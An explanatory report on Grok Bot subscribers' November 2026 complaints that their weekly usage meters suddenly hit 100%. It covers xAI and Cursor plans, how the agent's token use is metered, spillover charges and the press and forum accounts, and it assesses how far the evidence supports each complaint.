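# Grok Bot subscribers' reports of weekly usage limits jumping to 100% overnight, November 2026

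## Grok Bot, its subscriptions and the weekly allowance

Grok Bot is an AI agent made by the AI division of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company. A subscriber describes a job in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out on its own computer, often while the subscriber is doing something else. SpaceX's AI division began as a separate company, xAI, and has since been called SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI, so the name on its web pages depends on their age.

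Each paid plan that includes Grok Bot covers a limited amount of the agent's work per week. Over the weekend of 31 October and 1 November 2026, paying users said that their weekly allowance had suddenly run out, in some cases while the agent was idle. Musk replied to one of them that serving Grok Bot had cost too much relative to revenue, but he gave no figures and did not say what the company had changed. Much of the confusion comes from how the company sold the product in October and earlier, and from how little it had published about the size of the allowance.

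### What the agent does

SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot in beta on 11 August 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), gives examples from the company's own offices. One Bot enters notes from sales calls into the customer database and drafts the follow-ups. Another processes invoices that arrive by email.

Unlike a chatbot, which answers a prompt and then stops until the next one, an agent works in a loop. The model reads the task, picks an action such as opening a web page, reads the result, and repeats this until the job is done or it needs a human's approval. One short request can therefore require a lot of computing. In *Grok Bot is growing fast*, a Fortune report, Osmonbekov (2026) put the product at 800,000 paid weekly users in early October and noted that heavier users raise SpaceX's costs without necessarily paying more.

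Bots can also work in the background, so a subscriber who truthfully says "I wasn't using it" may not know that one was running. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, as of 23 October, said that closing the app, laptop or phone does not stop a job, because the job runs on a computer in the cloud. Users can also set up routines, which are saved workflows that start on a schedule or, where the product supports it, after some event. Several Bots can run at once on one account and pass work to each other. The company also advertised that Bots would in time start "picking up work before you need to ask".

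### Who runs it

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, in a deal that reportedly valued the combined company at around $1.25 trillion, and went public in June, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. xAI was then renamed twice. Real Python's *Grok*, a reference page for programmers, gives the current name as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, "formerly SpaceXAI and xAI". The company still used SpaceXAI in its August launch post, but by mid-October Smith (2026) was using SpaceXSI in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*. Much of the press still uses xAI, which is the simplest name for the company at every stage.

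Grok Bot runs on accounts with another company, Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in. Under the plans that most subscribers had until October, Cursor meters usage and bills for any extra, even for people who pay xAI for a Grok subscription and have never written code. They link their Grok subscription to a Cursor account, where their Grok Bot usage appears.

Events since the autumn suggest that Cursor now belongs to SpaceX. In July, Electrek's *Tesla caps employee AI spending at $200/week except for Grok* described the purchase of Cursor's parent, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock as still pending and expected to close that quarter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 8 July, treated the purchase as complete. The exact closing date is unclear, but the two businesses have since acted as one. SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* page refers to "the combined SpaceXSI and Cursor support operation",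 and since October the company has sold Cursor as part of its own subscription.

They are still formally separate, and Cursor's *Terms of Service* name Anysphere, Inc. as the contracting party. Another name change may be coming. An undated contract page from Cursor is headed "Cursor is now Grok Build" (Grok Build is xAI's coding tool), but the help pages still use the name Cursor.

### Plans and prices

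xAI was running two sets of Grok Bot plans side by side, and press reports in November 2026 gave different prices because each described only one set. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) listed tiers at $30, $100 and $200 a month. On the Korean site Wikitree, 송 (2026), in *머스크 “그록 봇 서빙 비용, 매출 대비 지속 불가능”*, relayed an account that the agent has no separate price and comes with SuperGrok (xAI's paid Grok plan, from $30) or a Cursor plan.

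The newer set dates from 12 October, less than three weeks before the complaints. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) announced a bundle of Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of the social network X. SpaceXSI's *Pricing* page had the same prices in late November, and Grok Bot starts at the third row:

| Plan | Monthly price | Grok Bot | Included usage, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
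| Free | $0 | No | Limited |
| Plus | $8 | No | Base |
| Premium | $30 | Yes | 4x Plus |
| Super | $100 | Yes | 15x Plus |
| Ultra | $200 | Yes | 50x Plus |

The usage multiples are easy to misread because they are relative to a plan that does not include Grok Bot. Among the plans that do, Ultra gives much more usage for the price than Premium or Super. Super gives 3.75 times as much usage as Premium for about 3.3 times the price, and Ultra gives 12.5 times as much as Premium for about 6.7 times the price.

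The older set is messier. At launch only the most expensive plans had Grok Bot: SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and the Premium seats on Cursor's Teams plan. Ten days later the company widened access to SuperGrok Plus, Cursor Pro+ and the cheaper Teams seats, according to a changelog from Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks xAI's documentation. By late October every paid individual Cursor plan included it, and so did ordinary SuperGrok and X Premium+, once linked to a Cursor account. Cursor's *Plans and billing*, a help page, sorted these individual plans into three tiers as of 25 October:

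| Tier | Cursor plan | Grok or X plan at the same tier | Cursor's description of the weekly allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Pro | SuperGrok, X Premium+ | "Weekly usage, below Pro+" |
| Middle | Pro+ | SuperGrok Plus | "Generous weekly usage, below Ultra" |
| Top | Ultra | SuperGrok Heavy | "Highest weekly usage" |

Someone who paid for both Cursor Pro and SuperGrok got the larger of the two allowances rather than the sum. Since the two plans are on the same tier, the second subscription added no Grok Bot usage.

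Prices within a tier differed considerably. eWeek's *Grok Cheat Sheet* lists SuperGrok at $30 a month and X Premium+ at $40. xAI's bundle announcement put the combined price of those two and Cursor Pro at $90, which leaves $20 for Cursor Pro. The cheapest paid route to Grok Bot was therefore about $20, and "starts at $30" is true only for people who signed up after the bundle arrived. Enterprise DNA's *xAI added a $100/month "SuperGrok Plus" tier* places that plan between existing ones at $30 and $300.

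Neither set has a separate Grok Bot subscription. There is a free trial, which Cursor describes as a usage credit with a seven-day window. The trial does not automatically become a paid plan.

Existing subscribers could keep their old plans or switch to the new ones, so by the end of October those who complained may have been on either. "Ultra" is the name of both an old Cursor plan and a new bundle plan, so a post from "an Ultra user" isn't enough to identify that person's allowance. "Premium" is the name of a bundle plan, an X plan and a type of Cursor team seat.

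### What subscribers knew about the allowance

The weekly allowance is the amount of Grok Bot work that a subscription includes each week. The usage meter shows the percentage used. A reset returns the meter to zero, normally on a fixed weekly schedule but sometimes as a gift from the company, for instance to a user who invites a friend. Usage depends on tokens, the pieces of words in which AI companies count what a model reads and writes. An agent uses many more tokens than a chatbot because the model has to read and write again at every step.

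Until June 2026, paying Grok users had a separate daily limit for each product, such as chat or image generation. xAI then began to replace these limits with a single weekly pool. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026) recorded that xAI added a section on the pool to its help pages on 28 June. That section of xAI's *FAQ* explained that users would see what percentage of the pool they had used, a breakdown by product, and the date and time of the next reset. It added that products would use up the pool at different rates, depending on how much computing they needed.

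On the older plans, Grok Bot has its own weekly limit, separate from the monthly pools that cover work in the Cursor editor. On the bundle, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*, Grok Bot, the Cursor editor and the Grok apps all draw on one weekly pool. A long coding session or a batch of generated videos can therefore raise a bundle subscriber's meter even when Grok Bot is idle. Subscribers who switched to the bundle in the second half of October may not have realised that their meter now included this other usage. On both kinds of plan, unused allowance expires, and work beyond 100% uses prepaid credit or is billed separately if the user has allowed that.

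Before November, the company gave no absolute number for the weekly allowance, whether in tokens, hours, tasks or dollars. It described the allowance on the older plans with the adjectives in the table above, and on the bundle as multiples of an undefined base. The Grok Bot FAQ told customers only that subscriptions "include weekly usage". The closest to a specific figure is in a thread on Cursor's user forum, *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, where a reply discusses a dashboard that showed $69.94 of Grok Bot work for one subscriber. That figure is the value of work already done, and does not show how much more the subscriber could have done before hitting the limit.

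The company had not published either of the two quantities behind the percentage, so a subscriber whose meter jumps cannot tell from it whether the allowance got smaller or the same work started to count for more. By 3 November Cursor had revised its *Plans and billing* page to cover the bundle, but its wording for the three older tiers was the same as on 25 October. The description "generous weekly usage, below Ultra" would have been just as accurate if the company had halved every allowance between those dates.

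### What the terms allowed

When SpaceXSI announced the bundle in October, it promised customers that each new tier would give more usage per dollar than the comparable plan it replaced. It also wrote that "Nothing changes for existing SuperGrok, Cursor, or X Premium subscribers", who could keep their plan, price and features. That sentence was about whether the new bundle would force anyone to switch plans. Subscribers on the older plans could fairly read it as reassurance about their allowance, but it is a stretch to read it as a commitment never to change the limits.

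SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 27 October, four days before the weekend of the complaints. They allow the company to impose rate limits at its sole discretion "to accommodate system resources or usage needs", and to modify the service for business or financial reasons. They require the company to warn customers of a change to a running plan only when it raises the price. It must then give "reasonable notice", and the new price applies from the next renewal so that the customer can cancel first.

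In the 5 May version of that clause, xAI promised 30 days' notice, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record* for xAI, part of a database that tracks companies' terms. The company dropped the fixed period between May and late October, and nothing connects the change to Grok Bot. The change probably made no difference here. A smaller allowance at the same monthly fee makes each piece of work more expensive, but the clause is about "subscription prices", which most naturally means the fee.

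People who got Grok Bot through an older Cursor plan had even less protection. A clause recorded in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* for Cursor lets Anysphere change or limit any part of the service "without notice to you" and excludes liability for changes to features that customers have paid for. X may similarly stop its paid services "with or without notice". Subscribers on the new Premium, Super and Ultra plans are also subject to the Bundled Subscription Terms, so the consumer terms are only part of their contract.

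## How the agent's work becomes a percentage on the meter

Cursor charges for the work a Bot does, so the number of messages a subscriber sends is a poor guide to how much of the weekly limit they have used. Cursor measures that work in "agent steps and tokens" for the free trial, and its staff have described paid plans similarly on the company's forum. Neither Cursor nor xAI has published how much each kind of step adds to the meter. Still, the general course of a job is clear enough to explain how some subscribers used up a week's allowance in a few days well before November.

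### One job, from request to charge

A run starts when a subscriber messages a Bot, for example to ask it to check a month of expense claims against the company's travel policy. A run can also start on a schedule, after an event such as a new Slack message, or when one Bot messages another. In that last case, according to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the second Bot wakes, handles the request and can reply later, all without the subscriber doing anything.

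Grok Bot's servers then choose which AI model will do the work. Subscribers can't choose it because "there is no model picker", according to xAI's *Settings and notifications*. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a forum thread from around the start of September, subscribers had found requests to two models they hadn't selected: Claude Opus 5, from xAI's competitor Anthropic, and a fast version of Grok 4.6. A Cursor staff member confirmed that Grok Bot picks such models on the server.

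This choice can change how much of the allowance the same work uses. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* describe Grok 4.7 Fast as the same model as Grok 4.7 at twice the standard token price, or one and a half times the standard price for very long prompts. A subscriber who repeats last week's request may therefore use more this week without having changed anything.

Next, the model reads the chat history and the new message, then starts its loop of actions, such as opening the folder of claims. Each action needs a new call to the model, and each call includes the text of the earlier ones. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a forum thread from September, a staff member said Grok Bot charges for tools, browser use, subagents (helper agents that take on part of a job) and rereading the conversation on every turn.

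A coding job may also add to a second meter. In reply to HarryMunro's post *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, staff said that Cursor agents started by a Bot run in the subscriber's own Cursor account and use the regular Cursor allowance, while talking to the Bot uses the Grok Bot allowance. Staff have therefore advised heavy users to use the Bot to manage the work and leave the programming to Cursor agents. This would save much less on the October bundle, where both kinds of work draw on the same weekly pool.

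Finally, Cursor turns the tokens into a charge. SpaceXSI's prices for outside developers give an idea of how different kinds of tokens might be weighted. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million tokens of new input and $6 per million tokens of output. Cached input, which is text the model has processed recently and for which the system can reuse stored results, costs $0.50 per million. All these prices double once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Cursor may use other weights for the weekly allowance, but rereading cached text probably still uses less of the allowance per token than reading new text.

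### The formula

The meter shows a fraction:

**displayed percentage = usage charged this week ÷ weekly allowance × 100**

The display apparently stops at 100%. Any work after that goes onto a different balance, so a subscriber at 100% can't tell from the weekly meter whether the last job barely reached the limit or went far past it.

In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, a Cursor Pro subscriber's dashboard showed $69.94 of work when the meter showed 35%. These figures suggest a weekly allowance of about $200, which was also the subscriber's guess. If the meter rounds to the nearest whole percentage, the range is $197 to $203. A staff member replied that the percentage was the accurate indicator, but neither confirmed nor corrected the guess.

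The estimate comes from one account and holds only if the meter and the dashboard use the same dollar values. If they do, a plan that cost $20 a month included roughly $870 of work a month at the dashboard's prices, which aren't what the work cost SpaceX. A large gap between the plan's price and the dashboard's price for the included work would fit what xAI told Grok subscribers in July about its wider weekly pool, which is that extra credits cost more per action than the usage included in a plan.

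The percentage can also rise without any new work, because it is usage divided by the allowance, and the allowance can shrink. For example, Cursor's documentation says that when a subscriber moves to a cheaper plan, usage from earlier in the week still counts against the new, smaller allowance. Someone who had used $90 of a $200 allowance would go from 45% to 90% if the allowance fell to $100. If it fell to $80, they would be over the limit and the meter would presumably show 100%. The percentage would rise in the same way if the company reduced the allowance.

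Upgrades have the opposite effect, but Cursor allows up to 24 hours for the weekly limit to move to the new tier after someone upgrades a linked SuperGrok plan.

### Why long chats cost more

Most people's chats with a Bot get long because the product encourages it. In *Grok Bots as always-on workers vs topic threads*, staff told Steven_Hertz that each Bot is an always-on teammate with one continuous conversation, and that subscribers are meant to use one Bot per job. But in *Grok Bot Ultra users*, the first advice from staff was to start a fresh conversation for every task. Several subscribers there had not known they could. They then disagreed about which plus button did it, and one recommended creating a new group chat with a single Bot in it.

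The illustrative example below uses the developer prices for Grok 4.7 to compare ten turns in a chat that already holds 150,000 tokens with ten turns in an empty chat. Each turn takes one call to the model and adds 3,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 tokens of output. Each call also rereads all earlier tokens at the cached price.

| Ten turns | Long chat | Fresh chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 1,680,000 tokens, $0.84 | 180,000 tokens, $0.09 |
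| New input | 30,000 tokens, $0.06 | 30,000 tokens, $0.06 |
| Output | 10,000 tokens, $0.06 | 10,000 tokens, $0.06 |
| Total | $0.96 | $0.21 |

The long chat costs about four and a half times as much for the same new work. If the long chat starts at 250,000 tokens, every call falls into the range where prices double, and the ten turns cost $2.92, about 14 times as much as in the fresh chat.

$0.96 is about half a percent of a $200 weekly allowance, so ten short exchanges in a long chat would not use up anyone's allowance. Allowances run out on jobs where a single request leads to many calls, each of which includes the old history.

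Grok Bot may not reread all of a long chat. Staff said it rereads the "whole history", but Cursor's guide describes a Bot that keeps summaries and important facts "without replaying every prior message". Grok 4.7 can take in at most 500,000 tokens at once, so Grok Bot must shorten the longest chats somehow. The direction in the example is probably right, but the ratio for a real chat could be smaller.

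When a subscriber in *Grok Bot Ultra users* asked how to clear some very long old chats, a staff member said there was no need, because a chat uses allowance only when someone sends a new message in it. The answer was about chats that people had stopped using, and it doesn't cover a Bot that has a routine.

### Scheduled and background runs

One Bot can own up to 50 routines, according to xAI's August product documentation, *Skills and routines*. Even a test run does real work, such as opening websites and changing files. The guide warns against routines that react to "every new message", partly because they consume usage.

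How often a routine runs has a large effect on usage. In *Grok Bot Ultra users*, staff warned that a routine set to run every few minutes runs about 100 times a day, and suggested running it hourly or a few times a day. If anything, that figure was too low, since a routine set to run every five minutes runs 288 times a day. Staff also recommended giving recurring jobs their own Bot to keep them separate from the long history of the subscriber's main chat.

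At the same illustrative prices, a routine that runs every 15 minutes and needs only one call per run would cost about $58 a week in a chat that stayed at 150,000 tokens, or 29% of a $200 allowance. The same routine would cost about $8 a week in a nearly empty chat. Many routines need more than one call because they have to open a page or search a mailbox before they can report that nothing has changed.

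Bots can also create work for each other. A group chat holds two to six Bots, and by default they decide among themselves which of them responds. Cursor's guide warns that parallel handoffs produce duplicate work.

In August, subscribers had limited means of finding out what had run. The app kept only the 20 most recent run records for each routine. For a routine on a 15-minute schedule, these cover five hours, so a subscriber who looked at 8 a.m. would see nothing from before about 3 a.m. By 13 November, xAI had also documented a chart of usage by Bot or by source, which is better suited to finding out what had run. Subscribers could also ask a Bot how much usage had gone and when the meter would reset, though it would report this only to its owner in a private chat.

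Grok Bot has a partial safeguard against forgotten routines. After a subscriber has been away for a long time, it may ask whether to keep the routines running, and may pause them if the subscriber doesn't answer. xAI said this was "to control unattended usage". Neither company says how long the absence has to be, but one night is unlikely to count.

### A $200 subscription used up in three days

The clearest case from before November opened *Grok Bot Ultra users*. A subscriber posting as olegdater had upgraded to Cursor Ultra at $200 a month and asked support why the allowance was disappearing. By the subscriber's account, support checked and said usage had reached 65% at the end of the first day, 84% after the second and 99% after the third. Support said all of it came from activity after the upgrade, mostly ordinary Grok Bot use, with a smaller share from automations.

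The meter rose by 65 points on the first day, 19 on the second and 15 on the third, after the subscriber had noticed the problem and cut back. Olegdater's export for the second and third days listed about 284 million tokens, about 84% of them cache reads. The meter rose by 34 points over those two days, so each point represented roughly 8 million tokens.

A staff member called the cache reads "the tell", meaning a sign that long conversations were to blame, but the figure is weaker evidence than that because short conversations also produce a high share of cache reads. In the fresh chat in the example above, cache reads make up 82% of the tokens after ten turns, regardless of how much each turn adds, as long as every turn adds the same amount. A subscriber who ran only short jobs of 11 or 12 calls could reach 84%. Long chats may still have been the cause, particularly if the system often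 failed to find the old text in its cache.

Cache reads made up 84% of the tokens but would have been a smaller share of the cost. At the standard prices, which are the same for Grok 4.6 and 4.7, they would have cost about $119. The remaining 45 million tokens would have cost between $91 and $273, depending on how many were output. Rereading would then account for 30% to 57% of the charge, so fresh chats alone might not have made the allowance last all week.

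Another subscriber in the thread had bought SuperGrok Heavy for $300 a month to be sure of having enough usage. After two and a half days, 70% of the Grok Bot allowance was gone, compared with 6% of the separate allowance for other Grok products. The subscriber admitted being a little inefficient on the first day.

These are individual accounts, but they agree that subscribers on the most expensive plans were running out of usage within days in September, more than a month before the complaints about sudden jumps. In olegdater's case, staff attributed the speed to the way Grok Bot charges for work. Both subscribers were using the product at the time, so their experience differs from a meter jumping while a Bot is idle.

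### What happens after 100%

On the older plans, reaching 100% doesn't necessarily stop a Bot. Further work can move on to the subscriber's other balances with Cursor, which is what subscribers and staff call spillover. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a staff member confirmed the order:

1. the Grok Bot weekly allowance
2. credits, which subscribers get from referrals or promotions
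3. On-Demand, the pay-as-you-go usage that Cursor bills on top of the subscription

The subscriber who started that thread had seen no prominent warning at 100% and discovered the charges later on the dashboard. The On-Demand total there combined all Cursor products, so it didn't show that Grok Bot was responsible. Staff said this was working as intended and passed on both complaints as feature requests.

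Staff first recommended setting the On-Demand limit to $0, which they said would prevent spillover altogether. They later corrected this, saying that a $0 limit stops paid On-Demand charges but a Bot can still spend credits. They said the only reliable protection was to watch the weekly meter and pause the Bot when it got close to 100%, which doesn't much help subscribers whose routines run overnight.

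Monthly On-Demand limits above zero aren't exact either. Cursor says a Bot that is already working can finish its run past the limit, and On-Demand stops only after that. If On-Demand is off, Grok Bot stops when the weekly allowance runs out, according to the documentation.

Spillover can affect other work on the account. One subscriber had automations that ran only on Cursor's own models. Grok Bot then used up both the allowance for other companies' models and the On-Demand budget, and the automations froze until the end of the month. Staff replied that no setting could confine Grok Bot to one pool.

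Subscribers on the October bundle have prepaid credit instead of On-Demand. They can turn on Auto Top-up, which buys more credit as the balance falls, and set a monthly limit on additional usage.

### Credits that fell too early

Staff also wrongly attributed one subscriber's lost credits to spillover, calling it "expected behavior, not a metering error". The subscriber, zayadur, who started *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, had noticed that credits drained only while a Bot was working. The staff member answered that the weekly allowance had run out and the rest was spillover. Zayadur replied that about $100 in credits had gone while the meter climbed from 0% to 75%. By the time it reached 100%, credits that had stood at $275 were gone.

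The staff member then conceded that the credits had fallen before the meter reached 100%, so spillover could not explain the drop. They suggested instead that zayadur had been using other Cursor features that bill credits directly, such as cloud agents. Zayadur replied that this was impossible because they had not used Cursor at all while trying Grok Bot.

Others described the same thing. One reported that Grok Bot had used 52 million Claude Opus tokens with the weekly meter at 38%, and asked whether this was a bug. Staff declined to say without seeing the account. In the thread about missing warnings, another subscriber reported spillover with the meter at 30%. One participant in the credits thread later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem, but staff didn't confirm this in that thread. Zayadur said the lost credits had not come back, and cancelled the subscription.

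The early loss of credits is better supported than most complaints about Grok Bot, because a staff member accepted the order of events in at least one account. Its cause remains unexplained. Zayadur suspected that Bots were using Claude models for their subagents and that Cursor charged these to credits, but staff said subagents run on the weekly allowance. Any fault concerned which balance was charged, and none of these subscribers showed that the weekly percentage itself was wrong.

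### Resets and promised savings

Subscribers may have extra resets in addition to the weekly one, such as those earned by inviting a friend, and each has an expiry date. They have to wait between using one reset and the next, but xAI does not say how long. An extra reset clears the usage charged so far but does not enlarge the allowance, so a Bot that used up the allowance in three days will use it up again in another three if it does the same work.

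Musk had also raised the prospect of the meter rising more slowly. In two posts on X late on 31 August, he announced upgrades to Grok Bot that would "soon" include automatic token optimization, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper* (2026). Basenor sells Tesla accessories and runs a news blog about Musk's companies. Token optimization usually means sending the model less text for the same job, for example by trimming old history from the prompt. Musk gave no date and didn't say how much it would save.

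Using fewer tokens per job would slow the meter only if Cursor kept the allowance and the charge per token the same. The company could instead reduce the allowance and keep some or all of the saving. A cheaper model would also slow the meter, but when Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September, SpaceXSI charged developers the same per token as for Grok 4.6.

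## What subscribers reported

Most of the press coverage starts from one post on X. On Sunday 1 November, @DogecoinNorway asked Musk whether a Grok Bot reset was possible, having reached 100% of the weekly limit with four days of the week left. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were 'unsustainably high'* quotes the user as writing, "Normally I don't even reach 100%." 송 reports that the post appeared at 20:11 UTC and mentioned many other people whose usage had run out very quickly that week. Musk replied 23 minutes later.

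Later articles added complaints from other subscribers, often in half a sentence and without naming them. TechSpot collected several. Begeek's *Grok Bot* (2026), a French report, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) described what happened to subscribers as a group. Derek Neighbors, who had a $200 plan, later made a more detailed comparison.

All of these accounts are unverified. They rest on what people said about their own meters.

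| Who | Date | Plan | Change in the meter | Time it took | Was the agent idle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @DogecoinNorway | 1 November | Unknown | Reached 100% | About three days | Unknown |
| Unnamed user | Around 1 November | Unknown | About 30% to 100% | Overnight | Unclear |
| Unnamed user in TechSpot | By 2 November | Unknown | 56% to 100% | One hour | Unknown |
| Unnamed user in TechSpot | By 2 November | Unknown | No reading; said the cap had halved | Unknown | Unknown |
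| Unnamed user in TechSpot | By 2 November | Unknown | No reading; said Grok Bot now cost about three times as much | Unknown | No, the estimate came from use |
| Subscribers in Begeek | By 3 November | Unknown | Sharp rise | Unknown | Yes, by their account |
| Subscribers in IBTimes UK | By 3 November | Unknown | Ran out or fluctuated | Overnight | Unknown |
| Derek Neighbors | Later | $200 a month | Used up the allowance | 14 hours, against seven days before | No |

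The jump from about 30% to 100% is the largest in the table and the least well sourced. The original post has not been found, so nobody can check which plan the user had or what their Bots were doing that night.

Subscribers reported several different problems. Some said the meter had jumped while they weren't using the agent. Others were using it and found that their allowance ran out much sooner than before. A few apparently saw a usage figure that kept changing. Press reports tended to describe all of these as "limits hit 100%", but a subscriber can have one problem without the others.

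### Jumps while the agent was idle

Begeek reported that subscribers had seen their weekly quota usage rise sharply when they weren't using the agent. This is the most serious of the complaints, because only actual use should count toward the quota.

TechSpot reported something similar, writing that people who normally never reached their limit were now doing so "even without using AI agents" or giving Grok Bot heavy tasks. That could describe people who hadn't used Grok Bot at all, or people who had used it every day for small chores, whose complaint would be about how much of their limit those chores used.

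"Idle" was also the subscriber's own judgement. To confirm that nothing had run, a subscriber would have had to check for routines, messages between Bots and, on the October bundle, use of other products during those hours. The short press versions of these reports don't mention anyone doing this.

"Overnight" is vague too. A subscriber who checks the meter at 11 p.m. and again at 8 a.m. can't tell from those two readings whether the percentage jumped all at once or climbed steadily through the night.

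The rise from 56% to 100% in an hour is better in this respect, since the user must have checked the meter twice within a short time. The meter of olegdater, the Cursor Ultra subscriber, rose 65 points on its heaviest day in September, while this user's rose 44 points in an hour. The true rise may be larger, because the display apparently stops at 100%. But TechSpot doesn't say whether a Bot was working during that hour, so the meter could have jumped while no Bot was running, or a job could have used a very large share of the weekly limit.

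### Faster depletion during use

Running out early is weak evidence of a change by itself, because subscribers on the most expensive plans were already using up a week's allowance in about three days in September. In the useful reports, subscribers compared the new rate with their own earlier weeks.

@DogecoinNorway did this roughly. A user who normally stays below 100% uses less than about 14 points a day on average. Reaching 100% four days early means averaging about 33 points a day, at least 2.3 times the usual rate. This assumes the meter last reset on the normal weekly schedule and the user gave Grok Bot about as much to do as usual. The quoted parts of the post don't directly support either assumption, though the user was plainly surprised.

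The user who said that the cap had halved had no published cap to compare. The user most likely saw familiar work take up about twice its usual share of the meter and inferred that a smaller cap was the cause. That observation could be right even if the cap had not changed.

Another user estimated from personal usage that Grok Bot had become about three times as expensive, meaning that the same monthly fee now bought about a third as much work. It is hard to tell how much of that change came from the jobs themselves without knowing which ones the user compared. The same request uses far more of the usage limit when the Bot has to search ten pages for an invoice instead of one.

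In the most extreme comparison, Neighbors reported that a $200 plan that had lasted seven days (168 hours) at full use now lasted 14 hours under a moderate load. The allowance appeared to be running out 12 times as fast, even with lighter use.

The real ratio depends on what the hours measure. If the 14 hours were working time spread over a couple of days, they should be compared with the working time in the earlier week. At eight hours a day for seven days, that would be 56 hours, and the ratio would fall to four. The workloads also differed, and "full" and "moderate" are impressions of how busy the agent was. A moderate load of browser work in a long chat may well use more tokens than a full day of short questions. The price also leaves some doubt about the plan, because Cursor Ultra and the bundle's Ultra plan both cost $200 a month. A subscriber who had moved from one to the other would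 have been comparing two different usage meters.

These estimates range from a factor of two to a factor of 12. They agree on the direction of the change, but they come from four people with different jobs and perhaps different plans, so an average would be meaningless.

### Readings that moved up and down

According to IBTimes UK, subscribers said their weekly allowances "were exhausted or fluctuated overnight". Fluctuation is different from running out, because a subscriber whose usage percentage rises and later falls back may have lost only the ability to plan around it.

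A subscriber who says "my allowance went up and down" most likely means the percentage on the screen, though this isn't entirely clear.

A falling percentage is normal after a reset or an upgrade. A fall without either would be unusual, especially if the figure then rose again without new work. Identifying such a case would require the readings, their times and the date of the next reset. The reports of fluctuation are therefore the least substantiated of the three kinds, and they are easy to overlook because a meter stuck at 100% attracts more attention.

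### The "rug pull" charge

"Rug pull" comes from cryptocurrency, where it describes promoters who attract buyers to a new coin, then disappear with the money and leave the buyers with something worthless. In complaints about AI subscriptions, the term has a milder meaning. It describes a company that wins customers with a generous offer, then withdraws it once they depend on it.

TechSpot found that people often used the phrase "indirect rug pull." "Indirect" probably refers to the price. xAI didn't raise the monthly fee or withdraw the product, but subscribers believed that the fee now bought much less. Shoppers make the same complaint when a chocolate bar gets smaller and the price stays the same, although they can check the bar's weight on the wrapper.

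The accusations against xAI aren't equally well supported. Several subscribers said they were getting less for their money. Some Reddit users were also angry at the company for cutting their limits without warning, which assumes that it did cut them. The harshest accusation is that xAI planned this from the start, attracting customers with large allowances it never meant to maintain. None of the user reports is evidence for that, because subscribers would have made the same complaints if xAI had misjudged how much people would use the product.

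The lack of notice mattered partly because subscribers pay by the month. Someone who renewed on 25 October had paid until late November, assuming the allowance would stay roughly the same. With a week's warning, that person could have cancelled, changed plans, or paused less important routines to save the allowance for essential work. A subscriber who finds the meter at 100% on a Sunday has fewer options, and the Bot may already have stopped partway through a task.

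Subscribers also risked extra charges if their usage spilled over into paid On-Demand. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a subscriber reported discovering the spillover only afterwards. If a weekly allowance runs out in three days instead of seven, there are four more days in which this can happen.

xAI's terms probably didn't oblige it to announce a smaller allowance, so the charge is better understood as one of unfair dealing than of breach of contract. Subscribers had some reason to feel misled, given the company's October assurance to people on existing plans. Musk had also been boasting that subscribers were using Grok Bot more each week as it became more useful, which is an awkward thing to celebrate shortly before people find that they can use it less.

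Some subscribers may also have remembered an earlier dispute over Grok's image and video tools. 송, citing Basenor, writes that Musk publicly promised higher limits in May after users complained, but by late June paying SuperGrok subscribers were reporting lower ones. Basenor put the video limit on the $300 Heavy plan at around 80 per reset period, down from more than 100 at the start of the year. xAI has not confirmed those numbers.

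That same weekend, on 31 October, xAI's competitor OpenAI announced on its help pages that several of its paid plans would measure usage in tokens from December and share it between ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's customers may not like the new arrangement any better, but they had a month to prepare for it. On 3 November, Begeek found that xAI's subscribers still did not know how their quotas would change.

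About 74 minutes after Musk's reply, Amjad Masad, the chief executive of Replit, posted that people enjoying subsidised AI subscriptions should prepare for a rug pull. The fee for such a subscription doesn't cover the cost of serving the customer, so investors or another part of the business pay the difference. Masad was using the phrase more broadly, to say that such offers don't last, whichever company makes them.

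The timing suggests that Musk's reply prompted the warning, but Masad named no company and gave no date, so the warning is unlikely to be proved wrong. Replit also sells an AI coding agent and competes with Cursor. Masad has to pay for computing too, and his view of the industry is reasonable, but his post adds nothing to what subscribers had said about their meters.

송 lists three other large sellers of AI subscriptions that changed their pricing or how they count usage in the same week. Not all of the changes were for the worse. Anthropic, for example, removed a five-hour limit for verified customers on its $200 plan without changing the price or the weekly limit.

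### How many subscribers were affected

The number of complaints is not enough to determine how many subscribers were affected. Grok Bot has roughly 800,000 paying weekly users. If 1% of them had lost most of their allowance overnight, those 8,000 people could easily have filled X and Reddit with complaints for a weekend while the other 99% noticed nothing. A change that affected everyone could also have produced the same number of complaints, because most customers never post about their subscriptions. The press accounts contain only a handful of specific complaints, and several articles retell the same exchange between @DogecoinNorway and Musk, so more coverage doesn't mean more affected users.

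People whose meters looked normal had little reason to say so, but their silence doesn't rule out a change that affected them too. If the same work began to use three times as much of every subscriber's allowance, anyone who had previously used less than a third of it would still finish the week below 100%, and many of those people would never look at the meter. Heavy users would notice first under almost any explanation, and they are also the most likely to discuss the product on forums.

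The number of subscribers had also doubled in a month, according to SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell. Twice as many customers would probably make about twice as many complaints about running out, even if the allowance and the charges hadn't changed. Many of the newer customers had only a few weeks of their own usage to compare with. This makes a general impression that "everyone is running out" less informative, though it doesn't account for reports from people who said they had never reached the limit before.

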